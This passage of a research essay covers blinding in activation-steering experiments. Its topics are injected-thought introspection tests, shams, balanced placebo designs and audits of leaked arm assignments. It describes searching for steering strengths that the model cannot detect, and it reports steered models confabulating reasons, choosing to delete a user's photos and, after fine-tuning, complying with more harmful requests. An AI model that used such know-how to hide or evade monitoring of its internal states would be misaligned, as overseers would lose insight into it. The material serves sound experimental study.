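McKenzie and colleagues began an unsteered model's reply with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered, off-topic answer, so that the model had the text without the vector. Continuing with a clean cache, the model corrected itself in 7.0% of runs with the shortest opening and in 11.3–13.5% with the longer ones. About 95% of these corrections improved the answer. In steered runs on the same source prompts, the model corrected itself only 2–3% of the time, and about half of those corrections improved the answer.

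The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to hinder a good one. An unsteered model often corrects the same text, but the comparison between its rate and the steered model's is less secure. To get long openings, the researchers used only prompts that had produced long off-topic passages, which excluded prompts on which the steered model had corrected itself early. This helps explain why the steered rate was 2–3% here but 7.4% in the main experiment. The researchers also didn't keep the steered counts for each length of opening.

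What happens after the restart is less clear. The vector keeps acting, yet the model can stay on topic. That might be because it now has a relevant sentence or two to build on. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 successful corrections by comparing three continuations, all under steering:

| Text before or during the continuation | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| No opening | 8.7 |
| On-topic opening written without steering, of matched length | 30.4 |
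| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The matched opening accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, a little under half. The researchers treat the rest as unexplained by recent on-topic text, though they allow that the model's specific correction may be more useful context than a generic opening. Selection could also explain some of the rest. The 447 cases are ones in which the second attempt scored higher than the first, so the last row contains only successes, while continuations from a matched opening could fail.

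The study's evidence from inside the model is also compatible with the model reacting to its own earlier text. The researchers found 26 internal features linked to self-correction, and switching them off reduced restarts by 25%. They identified these features without steering, by comparing answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one. Features selected this way could respond to a mismatch between the question and the written answer, without detecting a steering vector.

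The same kind of replay could help explain Qwen3-8B's negative picks. An experimenter would cut each active transcript just before a later call to `take_drug`, then have the unsteered model read it with a clean cache and make the choice. If the share of negative picks stayed at about three times the placebo share, the text alone would be enough to explain the rise. If it fell to the placebo level, the cause would more likely be the vector's direct influence on the choice or traces of earlier steering in the cache.

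## Detecting the intervention from the inside

The prompts, tool replies and timing can match across the active and sham arms, and the harness can prefill the model's turns so that its own writing matches too. The arms still differ in the intervention itself, which the model may be able to detect, much as patients in a psilocybin trial can feel the drug.

Introspection studies test for this kind of detection, but it biases the comparison in a study of how steering affects behaviour. The bias is roughly the difference in detection rates between the active and sham arms multiplied by the effect of detection on the outcome. If a model detects a "focused" vector in 20% of active runs and never in sham runs, and detecting it raises the maths score by 10 points, then detection accounts for 2 points of the gap.

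### Lindsey's injection experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variants of a test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, Anthropic, October 2025). The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half of the trials. After a prefilled "Ok.", the user asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" On injection trials, the researcher adds a concept vector to the activations from just before this question until the end of the answer. Control trials use the same text without the vector.

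Lindsey made the vectors from 50 ordinary words, such as "bread" and "secrecy". The vector for "bread" is the model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about bread", minus the average over 100 other words. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. The grading enforced internality by requiring the model to claim detection before mentioning the concept, and then to name it correctly. An answer that mentioned the concept before calling it an injected thought failed, because the model could have inferred the injection from the word it had just written.

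Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer (about two-thirds through the model). None of the nine production models Lindsey tested gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. An observer who guessed "active" only after such a success would be right about 60% of the time. Detection alone may reveal more, because the 20% excludes trials in which the model noticed something but named the wrong concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the newest and most capable of the nine models, so later ones may do better, although capability didn't predict performance well among the rest.

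The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Just 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had recognised what was happening. Studies of behaviour under steering are closer to this case, because they rarely tell the model about the steering. Still, the "yes" rate roughly doubled under injection, so the answers give some information about which arm the model is in, even if it didn't recognise the injection.

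In another of Lindsey's experiments, the harness prefilled the model's turn with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When the harness injected the "bread" vector over the sentence before the prefill, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason for having said it. Injecting the vector after the prefill didn't have a similar effect. This is a problem for hidden-condition experiments that use prefills, because a model can accept a prewritten turn as its own in the active arm and call the same turn a mistake in the sham arm.

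### A push towards "yes"

The main objection to the injection test is that steering may raise the rate of "yes" answers to any question. As in the earlier example of the "calm" vector, let *x* be the log-odds of the answer, here "yes". Without steering, the model confidently denies detecting anything, so *x* is very negative. Any disturbance that makes the model less sure of its answers moves *x* towards zero, so some denials become claims of detection.

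Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. The rate of "yes" didn't rise, but a rate near zero can stay near zero even when *x* rises a lot. Suppose *x* starts at −4 for the question about injected thoughts and at −10 for the question about penguins, and steering adds the same 6 to both. The model then claims an injection 88% of the time but says penguins live at the North Pole only 2% of the time.

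*Introspection or confusion?* steered Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, with a vector for text in capitals and compared its answers to the question about injected thoughts with its answers to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" As the steering got stronger, the log-odds of "yes" rose together for both questions, and they followed the same pattern across layers. At one intermediate strength the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so a check based on answer rates would have counted this as introspection. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way. The post concludes that the apparent introspection is confusion, but this may not hold for every vector. A commenter repeated the test on Gemma 2 with vectors made by Lindsey's method and found that the log-odds for the two questions separated for some concepts, such as "sandwich", and hardly did for others,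 such as "water".

*Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. It measures how much injection changed the log-odds of "yes" on the detection question, minus the change on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The average difference was close to zero (+0.013, 95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163), but individual models varied widely. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. The narrow interval therefore can't describe variation between models, and the average is little help to an experimenter who works with one of them.

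The post describes two further tests meant to identify the cause. In the mismatch test, the prompt asked about a thought of oceans while the harness injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept. No model said "yes" significantly more often when the concepts matched. This is evidence against the models identifying the injected concept, but it doesn't rule out that they detected a disturbance without identifying its content.

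The inversion test reversed the correct answers. In several models, steering pushed answers to questions like "Is the Earth round?" towards "no", whereas a bias towards "yes" would have strengthened the correct answer. This suggests that steering reduced confidence in both directions. The detection question, now "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", gave messy results. Under injection, Qwen-14B became more likely to answer "yes", which was incorrect.

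In a reply, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that the vector stayed on while the models answered in all these tests, which adds noise to the answer and makes the injected concept easier to name. Their own method removes both problems by switching the vector off before the model answers, although some answers to unrelated questions still shifted in their controls.

The objection also makes replications harder to interpret. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B detected and named the injected concept 20% of the time under Anthropic's procedure, the same rate as Opus 4.1. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that, across 40 combinations of layer and strength, a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole increase in how often that model claimed to detect an injection. If the vector is still active after the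 model says "yes", it can lead the model to name the concept.

A test without yes/no answers avoids the problem, because a general push towards "yes" can't help the model. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a task in which the harness injects a concept at one of ten positions in the text and the model has to say which. Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all beat the 10% expected from guessing, even with the position labels shuffled. Writing the concept word at the position instead of injecting the concept left accuracy low. The researchers screened the concepts beforehand, so other vectors may be harder to locate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites another above-chance result on a task without yes/no answers. At least some open models, including one whose "yes" answers were worthless as evidence, therefore have information about an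 injection that confusion doesn't explain.

### Separating a "yes" bias from detection

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the injection test on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts and nearly 88,000 injection trials. Detection rates depended heavily on the layer:

| | Claims detection | Names the concept | False alarms |
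|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

With so few control trials, the true false-alarm rate could be several per cent. The detection rates also exclude incoherent answers, which were common at high strengths. For Llama, the researchers kept only strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more. The Llama result is also disputed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, and further checks at layers 70, 84, 90 and 100 didn't change that. Lederman and Mahowald found that detection was highest at much earlier layers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

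Their controls are more demanding than Lindsey's. On 20 ordinary factual and personal questions, steering hardly raised the rate of "yes", with a few exceptions such as Qwen claiming a special interest in fruit in 22.7% of steered trials. The researchers also asked questions that resembled the injection prompt but should still get a "no". In one version, the steered model read a transcript of an experiment on another AI model and judged whether someone had injected a thought into that model. It had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it said "yes" about as often as it did about itself. At those layers, steering seems to produce a "yes" to any question phrased like the injection prompt.

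At other layers, the model claimed injections into itself far more often than into the other model, and the researchers concentrated on these layers. Even there, it sometimes affirmed false control statements. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it had hands it could feel in 29% of coherent answers. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, a claim it always rejected without steering. Its detection rate for real injections at that layer averaged 53.9% across strengths.

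Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection remains after allowing for the bias. Comparing rates has the weakness described above, because a model may start out much surer that it has no hands than that nobody has injected a thought. Their better evidence comes from intermediate layers, where they estimated how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without steering. On the factual questions, steering lowered the ratio, which a uniform push towards "yes" wouldn't do. The higher ratio in the denied trials also means that these models, like the smaller one Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, can carry a signal of the injection while answering "no".

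The researchers found a separate problem with the comparison with another model. The prompt with the transcript was long, and when they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it also reported far fewer injections at early layers. Prompt length had therefore produced much of the gap between its answers about itself and its answers about the other model. When they used a short prompt about another model, called "Chat", the model answered "yes" much more often than with the long version, though often still less than when asked about itself. An earlier version of the paper took the gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states, but Lederman and Mahowald now say they have lost confidence in that reading. The effect of length also weakens their choice of layers, which relied on the same gap.

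### Noticing without knowing what

The paper's central claim is that models can detect that a concept was injected without detecting which one. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words and didn't resemble the injected concept.

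Lederman and Mahowald ran three more experiments to separate detecting an intervention from naming the concept. In one, they replaced the prefilled "Ok." with the concept word, as in "Bread." Neither model gave any false alarms, even though both could see the odd reply. Under steering, the prefilled concept word raised Qwen's correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8%) and its detection by at most 11.4 (from 22.7% to 34.1%).

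In another experiment, they switched the vector off at the end of the user's message. Qwen's detection rate changed little, but it named the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or late layers. In the last experiment, they examined the order in which the parts of the answer appeared. The claim of detection was often clear from the first token, and wrong guesses came about 12 words in. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for the earliest injection layer and 43 for the latest one tested, as if the active vector needed time to override "apple".

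Stopping the steering early doesn't prevent a model from detecting it. A test of whether the model can identify the active vector, like UK AISI's ten-option test, can miss a model that detects only that something happened.

It is less clear what the model notices. Lindsey's design has only normal and injected trials, so it cannot distinguish a model that detects changes to its activations from one that detects anything unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues argue that the models detect anomalies in general.

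This seriously weakens the case for introspection, but an experiment with an ordinary sham arm is still vulnerable. Only the active arm contains an anomaly, so a model that detects it can infer which arm it is in. A possible remedy is to make the sham equally unusual, for instance by injecting a random vector, though in Lindsey's tests Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors less readily than concept vectors.

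### What training can produce

The models discussed so far had no special training for the task. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report injections, using 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, the harness injected a concept and the model had to name it. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest had either random noise or no injection. The researchers then tested the models on 121 concepts that weren't in the training set:

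| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Names the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm on clean trials in this test, though Gemma did in 4–6% of trials in a later test that varied the position of the injection. The first column of figures is the relevant one for most experiments, because few people steer a model that has had this training. The other columns show that the information is present and that a model can learn to use it.

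The trained detectors were specialised. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested Gemma on vectors built by other methods and scaled to the same size. Detection depended on the angle between a new vector and the one the training method would have given for the same concept. When the cosine similarity was about 0.7 or more (1 means the same direction), the model detected 64–96% of injections. Below 0.3, it detected 9% or less, and it detected none of the random directions. The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognise certain directions rather than anomalies in general. This may be partly because the training set taught the model to treat random noise as no injection. A model trained to report any disturbance might generalise further.

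Their theoretical argument for why detection is learnable also helps explain why strength matters. If ordinary activations vary around an expected value in a bell-shaped way, the strength of the signal available to an ideal detector is

SNR = *α* √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*)

where *α* is the steering strength, *v* is the vector and Σ describes how activations normally vary between prompts. The signal grows in proportion to the strength. It is also larger when the vector points in a direction in which activations seldom vary, so two vectors of the same length can differ greatly in how conspicuous they are. With equal numbers of steered and unsteered runs, an ideal detector would be right 69% of the time at an SNR of 1, 84% at 2 and 98% at 4. A real model will do worse, because this detector knows the vector and what the activations should have been. In the trained Gemma model, detection was near zero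 at strengths below 1 and above 90% at strength 2.

Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. On factual questions, vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer succeeded more often after training in all five models, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. So a model may notice an intervention and still show its full effect, in which case the loss of blinding distorts the results less. This is only weak evidence about other models, because the training also changed these models in other ways. Gemma's accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%.

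### Looking for steering that goes unnoticed

Experimenters who want to study behaviour could look for an intervention strength that changes what the model does without the model being able to detect it. In 2026, a researcher built a prototype tool to search for such strengths. For each layer, it first finds the highest strength at which the model still writes coherently and answers simple questions correctly, then tries fractions of it. At each strength, a judge model scores how strongly the concept shows up in the model's stories and descriptions, and a separate test measures whether the model detects the intervention.

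The researcher ran the search with three concepts on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. For "garlic", nearly every Gemma setting with an effect score above 30% had a detection rate above 90%. "Silk" did better at layer 29 with 85% of the maximum dose, where its effect score was 48.2% and its detection rate was zero. In manual tests at that setting, the model stayed coherent and completed its tasks. "Wrists" had a couple of possible settings, but they had too few trials to trust. On Qwen, the effect score never rose above 5.6%, so the steering was too weak to be useful even if it went undetected.

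The zero for "silk" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tool measured whether the model could name the concept. The harness began the model's answer with a statement that the model had detected a thought, and counted a detection only if the model then named the right concept. The researcher chose this method to catch models that recognise a concept but would otherwise deny it. A model that noticed a disturbance but guessed "apple", the most common kind of error in Lederman and Mahowald's data, would be scored as having noticed nothing. A search that scored detection without requiring the name, and compared the results with unsteered trials, could show that the model can detect the "silk" setting. The researcher also tried to read detection from the model's internal signals, but couldn't calibrate those measures well enough to use them.

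## Hiding the assignment and testing whether it stayed hidden

Most leaks in the harness happen because someone wrote the active and sham arms as two separate programs. If the arms differ at only one point in the code, there is much less to hide and check.

### Building the two arms

The experimenter first needs to draw the assignment somewhere the model can't reach. If the model has a command line, the assignment can't appear in any file, environment variable or process name inside its container. A separate process can randomly assign each run to active or sham and release the assignment only to the function that applies the steering. A simulated user, or any other model that writes text for the run, shouldn't have access to it.

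Both arms then run through the same code. In this sketch, the arm changes a single number:

```
check_arguments(request)
arm = private_store.arm(run_id)
strength = request.strength if arm == "active" else 0
add_vector(request.state, strength)
private_log.write(run_id, arm, strength)
return {"status": "ok"}
```

Adding a vector multiplied by zero leaves the activations unchanged, so the sham run is an ordinary unsteered run that has loaded the same files and passed the same checks as the active run. Some steering methods change the activations even at strength zero. For example, a method that replaces the activations with an autoencoder's approximate copy introduces a copying error. Comparing the zero-strength output on a few prompts with the output when the steering code is removed will reveal this.

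A zero-strength run can also expose differences between serving systems. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied requests with a mildly objectionable framing, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B asked for clarification on 42 of 100 such requests. Those responses came from a hosted service, but the steered runs used a separate copy of the model because steering requires direct access to the weights. A vector for asking clarifying questions changed the rate on 50 test requests from 0% at the strongest negative setting to 86% at the strongest positive one. At strength zero the rate was 40%, and 48 of the 50 answers received the same label as their hosted counterparts. A run without any steering code produced 21 clarifying questions, compared with 20 at strength zero.

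The two systems therefore behaved alike on this measure, though 50 requests are too few to rule out a difference of a few points. If the hosted answers had been the only sham arm, any such difference would have looked like an effect of steering, so it's safer to run both arms on the same system.

### Comparing the text streams

With fixed tool replies, the experimenter can compare the text in the two arms character by character. The model's own writing can vary between arms, so the experimenter can replace the model with a script that makes the same calls in both. The script should include edge cases, such as an invalid strength, an unknown state and a second call before the first has been cleared. The harness fills in all templates and saves everything it would have put in the model's context. The experimenter then compares the saved files, and any difference, even an extra space, is a fault.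 Run codes and other deliberately random text need the same random seed in both arms for this test.

In the real experiment, researchers can pair each active run with a sham run that has the same prompt and sampling seed. Tagliabue and colleagues did this in their button experiment, so they could pool the working and fake relief button arms when they analysed first choices, giving them 808 trials per button pair and model.

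They also recorded how far the activations pointed along the pain direction, both at the steered layer and at a later one. These measurements confirmed that the steering was on, the working button removed it and the fake button didn't. Every experiment of this kind needs this check, because the two text streams would also match perfectly if the steering code had silently failed in the active arm.

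### Keeping the graders blind

A grader who knows which arm an answer came from can reintroduce the bias the harness was built to prevent. Jalal-Kamali's study shows how sensitive model graders can be to a single field in their instructions. Six models labelled answers without being told which model had written them, but they could read a note on what each request was meant to probe. Jalal-Kamali then had them relabel 216 answers twice, once with the same instructions and once without the note. They reproduced 96.3% of the original labels with the note and 86.6% without it. The difference was largest, at 16.7 points, in the category with the finest distinctions between labels.

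The note described the request rather than an experimental arm, and the comparison can't show which set of labels was more accurate. But a field such as `condition: active` would give a grader an even more direct hint about what to expect. Graders should receive answers from both arms in one shuffled batch, with new random codes and no tool logs. If steering makes the prose strange, a grader may still recognise the arm. That knowledge would have less influence on the grade if the grader were asked a narrow question, such as whether the answer claims that anything changed, than if they rated how "affected" the model seems overall.

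### Three kinds of sham

A sham at strength zero isn't the only option. The experimenter can also inject a random vector of the same size, or a real vector for some other concept. Each sham answers a different question:

| Sham | Question | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing applied | Does the steering change the outcome at all? | Any disturbance of that size |
| Random vector of equal size | Does this direction do more than an arbitrary one? | Any vector with a meaning |
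| Vector for another concept | Does this concept do more than that one? | A third concept that overlaps with the first |

The unsteered runs of McKenzie and colleagues are an example of the first kind. Those runs showed that steering caused the models to restart their answers, but not how.

The choice of sham can determine the conclusion. Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo-2-32B for two turns, stopped, and then offered the model a tool that would restore the steering. After full-strength positive steering, the model used the tool at the first offer in 13.5% of 200 conversations. The rate was 6.5% after random steering and 10% with no steering. The comparison with random steering suggests that the model seeks out the positive state (*p* = 0.03), but the comparison with no steering gives no clear evidence of this (*p* = 0.35). Berg and Kaiser suggest that random steering may have made the model use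 tools less.

A random vector can have substantial effects. *As a Language Model* (2026) steered three models along a direction for disclaimers about being an AI, and used a random vector of equal size as the control. The control had no appreciable effect in Llama or Gemma, but in Qwen it reduced disclaimers by 25 points, for reasons the researchers couldn't confirm. An experiment that uses a random vector as the sham therefore also needs a zero-strength arm to measure the random vector's effect.

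The opposite worry is that a random vector with no effect on the outcome may have done nothing at all. Jalal-Kamali checked for this in a test that removed a direction from the activations instead of adding one. Removing the clarification direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction hardly changed the number of questions, which came to 19 and 23, but it did change the wording of 42 answers in the first set and 44 in the second.

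One or two random vectors are too few because their effects vary so much. In the main experiment by Tagliabue and colleagues, the pain vector made Qwen 2.5 32B choose the harmful button more often than ten pooled random directions did, in all five pairs where that button also promised relief. They later tested 100 more random directions one by one. The model chose the harmful button 44% of the time under the pain vector and 22% under the median random direction, but 22 of the 100 random directions had at least as large an effect as the pain vector. If the pain vector were another random direction, it would rank that high about 23% of the time. In four comparisons where the harmful button offered no relief, at most five of the 100 random directions matched the pain vector, which is much better evidence that it differs from a random direction. Berg and Kaiser had a clearer result in a different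 test, where their vector for positive and negative states outdid all 24 random directions in each of seven models.

In that test, the harness steered the model while it processed a text about one of two "zones" with meaningless names, and the model then chose between the zones. The text was the same in all conditions and the steering was off by the time the model chose, so only the KV cache differed. As a third kind of sham, Berg and Kaiser built vectors of equal size for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models where positive and negative steering had a clear effect, these vectors had smaller effects. Some of them moved the choice the same way whether the harness added or subtracted them, which suggests a general preference for or against the steered zone. Reversing the sign is an easy extra control, because an effect that depends on the concept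 should reverse too.

How much a concept sham can show depends on how close it is to the concept under study. Tagliabue and colleagues steered the 32B model with vectors for fear and sadness as well as pain, all of the same size. These are the percentages of first choices in which it chose to delete the user's photos when the button made no mention of relief:

| Alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
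|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Turn on a desk lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |

If fear were the only sham, the effect would look specific to pain in both rows. But sadness reproduces most of the effect in the first row and almost none in the second. The most useful sham is the concept a sceptic would name as the real cause.

Random and concept shams also help hide the assignment from a model that can detect only that something is unusual, although some vectors are more noticeable than others.

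### Crossing the arm with what the text says

All of these designs are meant to keep the text the same. The alternative is to vary the text on purpose, independently of the run's actual arm. For each run, the harness randomly sets whether the steering is on and, in a separate draw, whether the tool replies "steering applied" or "no steering applied", which gives four kinds of run.

In psychology's balanced placebo design, half of the participants receive a drug and half a placebo, and within each half, some are told they received the drug and others that they received the placebo. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) describes the design's use with healthy volunteers to separate the effects of alcohol, caffeine, nicotine and other substances from the effects of expecting them.

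Suppose a steering experiment of this kind asks the model whether it feels changed, and the model says yes at these invented rates:

| | Told active | Told sham | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering on** | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| **Steering off** | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| **Effect of steering** | 15 points | 15 points | |

A leaking design has only two of these four cells, the active arm with the text "steering applied" (70%) and the sham arm with the text "no steering applied" (10%). The whole 60-point difference is then attributed to steering. The crossed design shows that steering accounts for 15 of those points and the text for 45. The difference between active and sham within each column estimates the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of steering with the cue held fixed.

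The effect of steering can differ between the two columns. If the rate in the top left cell were 85%, steering would add 30 points when the text said steering was on and 15 when it said steering was off. This would be an interaction, and no single number would describe the effect of steering. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains why this matters for ordinary drug trials, which assume that the effects of expectation and treatment add up. If they don't, subtracting the placebo result from the drug result overestimates or underestimates the drug's effect.

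An interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. Steering adds 15 points in both columns of the table, but in log-odds it adds 0.65 when the text reads "active" and 1.10 when it reads "sham". An experimenter who thinks of steering as a push on the log-odds would conclude that the "active" announcement weakened it. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before the data come in.

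Interactions also take more data to detect than average effects. With 200 runs in each cell, the standard error of the average steering effect in this example is about 3 points, which is small enough to establish an effect of 15. The standard error of the difference in steering effect between the two columns is about 6 points, and halving it would take four times as many runs.

Models suit this design better than people do. *Interaction between drug and placebo effects* recommends giving each participant several of the conditions in turn, because comparing people with themselves reduces noise, but participants remember their earlier sessions. With a model, an experimenter can run the same prompt and seed through all four cells, each in a fresh context, so no copy of the model has any record of the others.

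Szeider's follow-up conditions, which varied a tool's description and reply separately, had a similar logic but no real intervention to cross them with.

### The false statements

In two of the four cells, the harness gives the model false information. Miller and colleagues stress that such deception goes further than ordinary blinding. In a normal placebo trial, participants know that they will receive either the drug or a placebo, but not which. In the balanced placebo design, investigators lie to some participants about which one they are getting. Miller and colleagues object that the participants can't give informed consent, that they may be upset when they find out, and that patients in particular may lose trust in their doctors. When they wrote, they knew of no trial that had used the design with patients.

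It is an open question whether lying to a model can wrong it, but lying has practical drawbacks either way. A model that detects steering internally may notice that "no steering applied" is false, and the text then fails to create the intended belief. If the transcripts end up in training data, later models could learn to distrust a harness's statements about experiments, which would make this and other designs less useful.

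Miller and colleagues propose "authorized deception", in which participants learn, before deciding whether to take part, that the researchers will mislead them about some aspect of the study. The equivalent for a model is a sentence in the prompt of every run, such as "Some statements about steering in this experiment are false." The sentence can't reveal the arm, though it may weaken the effect of the statements. The evidence from people is limited. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers threatened students with electric shocks that never came. A warning that psychologists occasionally use deception made no difference to the students' anxiety, pulse or breathing, but it was much vaguer than the warning Miller and colleagues recommend.

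An experimenter can also get all four combinations of actual and indicated condition without telling the model anything false. The prompt could explain that an indicator shows whether the steering is on, and that it is wrong in 20% of runs. Out of 1,000 runs, half of them active, the indicator would read "active" in 400 active runs and 100 sham runs, and "sham" in 100 active runs and 400 sham runs. Because the errors are random, active and sham runs with the same reading can be compared fairly. The comparisons are less precise, however, because two of the combinations have only 100 runs each, and the indicator would create a weaker expectation than a flat statement.

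Experimenters can also add runs in which the prompt truthfully leaves open whether the intervention is active. In a trial of the sedating drug hydroxyzine, *Drug*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation* combined the balanced design with a third group that took both the drug and the placebo without being told which was which. Lederman and Mahowald similarly used a prompt from Lindsey that tells the model only that injections happen on half of the trials. Comparing these runs with the four cells of the balanced design shows whether the effect of steering under an open prompt is closer to its effect when the prompt announces steering or when the prompt denies it.

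### An audit by a text-only guesser

Sometimes the text can't be identical in both arms, for instance because a simulated user writes part of it. The experimenter can then test whether the text reveals the arm by having a person, a language model or a trained classifier guess the arm from the text of a run alone.

The audit should first cover only the text that the harness or the simulated user supplied. If a guesser beats chance on this text, it contains a leak that the experimenter can repair. If the simulated user responds to the model under test, its messages may also carry traces of the model's steered writing, so this part of the audit works best on scripted conversations.

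The experimenter repeats the audit with the model's own output included. If the guesser succeeds only with that output, the steered writing, not the harness, probably revealed the arm. This kind of leak matters mainly in studies of self-reports. The transcript must stop before the model's final report, or the guesser can copy the answer from it.

Holtzman and West's test of whether stories reveal a secret word is a good template. They showed the guesser two texts at a time, in both orders, because several models favoured one position regardless of content. They also used two-sided tests, since a guesser that is reliably wrong has also picked up a signal. For an audit, each pair would consist of one active and one sham run. Pairs make small differences easier to spot, but single runs better indicate what the model under test could infer.

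The guesser's accuracy also depends on its instructions. When writers had tried to avoid everything connected with their secret word, Claude Opus 4.6 matched stories to words correctly only 25.0% of the time. When Holtzman and West told it to look for topics that seemed deliberately absent, its accuracy rose to 59.5%. Grok 4 improved from 30.3% to 69.8%, whereas DeepSeek stayed close to 48%. Auditors who use a single prompt can therefore miss a leak or misjudge its size. It helps to describe the experiment to the guesser and give it labelled examples from both arms.

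A classifier trained on labelled runs needs to be tested on separate runs, because with enough features it can fit any set of labels. Jalal-Kamali trained a classifier to predict from Llama's activations whether the model was about to ask for clarification, and scored it only on requests it hadn't been trained on. Repeating the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels showed what accuracy to expect by chance. A second classifier, trained on the activations of a much smaller model that had read the same prompts, was right 72% of the time, compared with 87% for the first. Much of what the first classifier seemed to detect about Llama's state was therefore available from the prompt alone. A guesser that sees only the text provides the same kind of baseline for claims about introspection.

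### How many runs an audit needs

Suppose a guesser identifies the arm correctly in 130 of 200 runs, half of them active, or 65%. Chance would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. The result is 30 runs above that, so

*z* = 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

which would happen by luck only a few times in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the guesser's accuracy runs from about 58% to 71%.

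Small leaks take far more runs to find. An audit needs about 780 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% accuracy from 50% at the 5% significance level. With 200 runs, it would miss such a leak about 70% of the time. These calculations assume independent runs. If the 200 runs come from 20 prompts repeated ten times each, the effective sample size is smaller, and the experimenter should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

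### Bang's blinding index

Overall accuracy can hide what happens in each arm. Medical researchers often use an index from 2004, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, which they calculate separately for each arm:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

"Don't know" answers count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everyone in the arm guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equal in number. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the index with two alternatives.

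Imagine that a model has to guess its own arm at the end of each run, with 100 runs in each arm:

| | Guesses "active" | Guesses "sham" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Active arm** | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| **Sham arm** | 50 | 30 | 20 | −0.20 |

Most of the 0.40 reflects a general tendency to say "active", because the model also guessed "active" in half of the sham runs. The sum of the two indices, 0.20, is a better measure of how much the guesses depend on the real arm than the 0.40, which on its own looks like a serious failure of blinding.

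In one extreme case, all 42 patients in the active arm of an acupuncture trial guessed that they had received real acupuncture, for an index of 1, but so did 19 of the 21 patients in the sham arm, for an index of −0.81. The two indexes sum to only 0.19. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* proposes replacing both with the difference between the arms in the share of patients who guess "active", which is about 10 percentage points in this trial.

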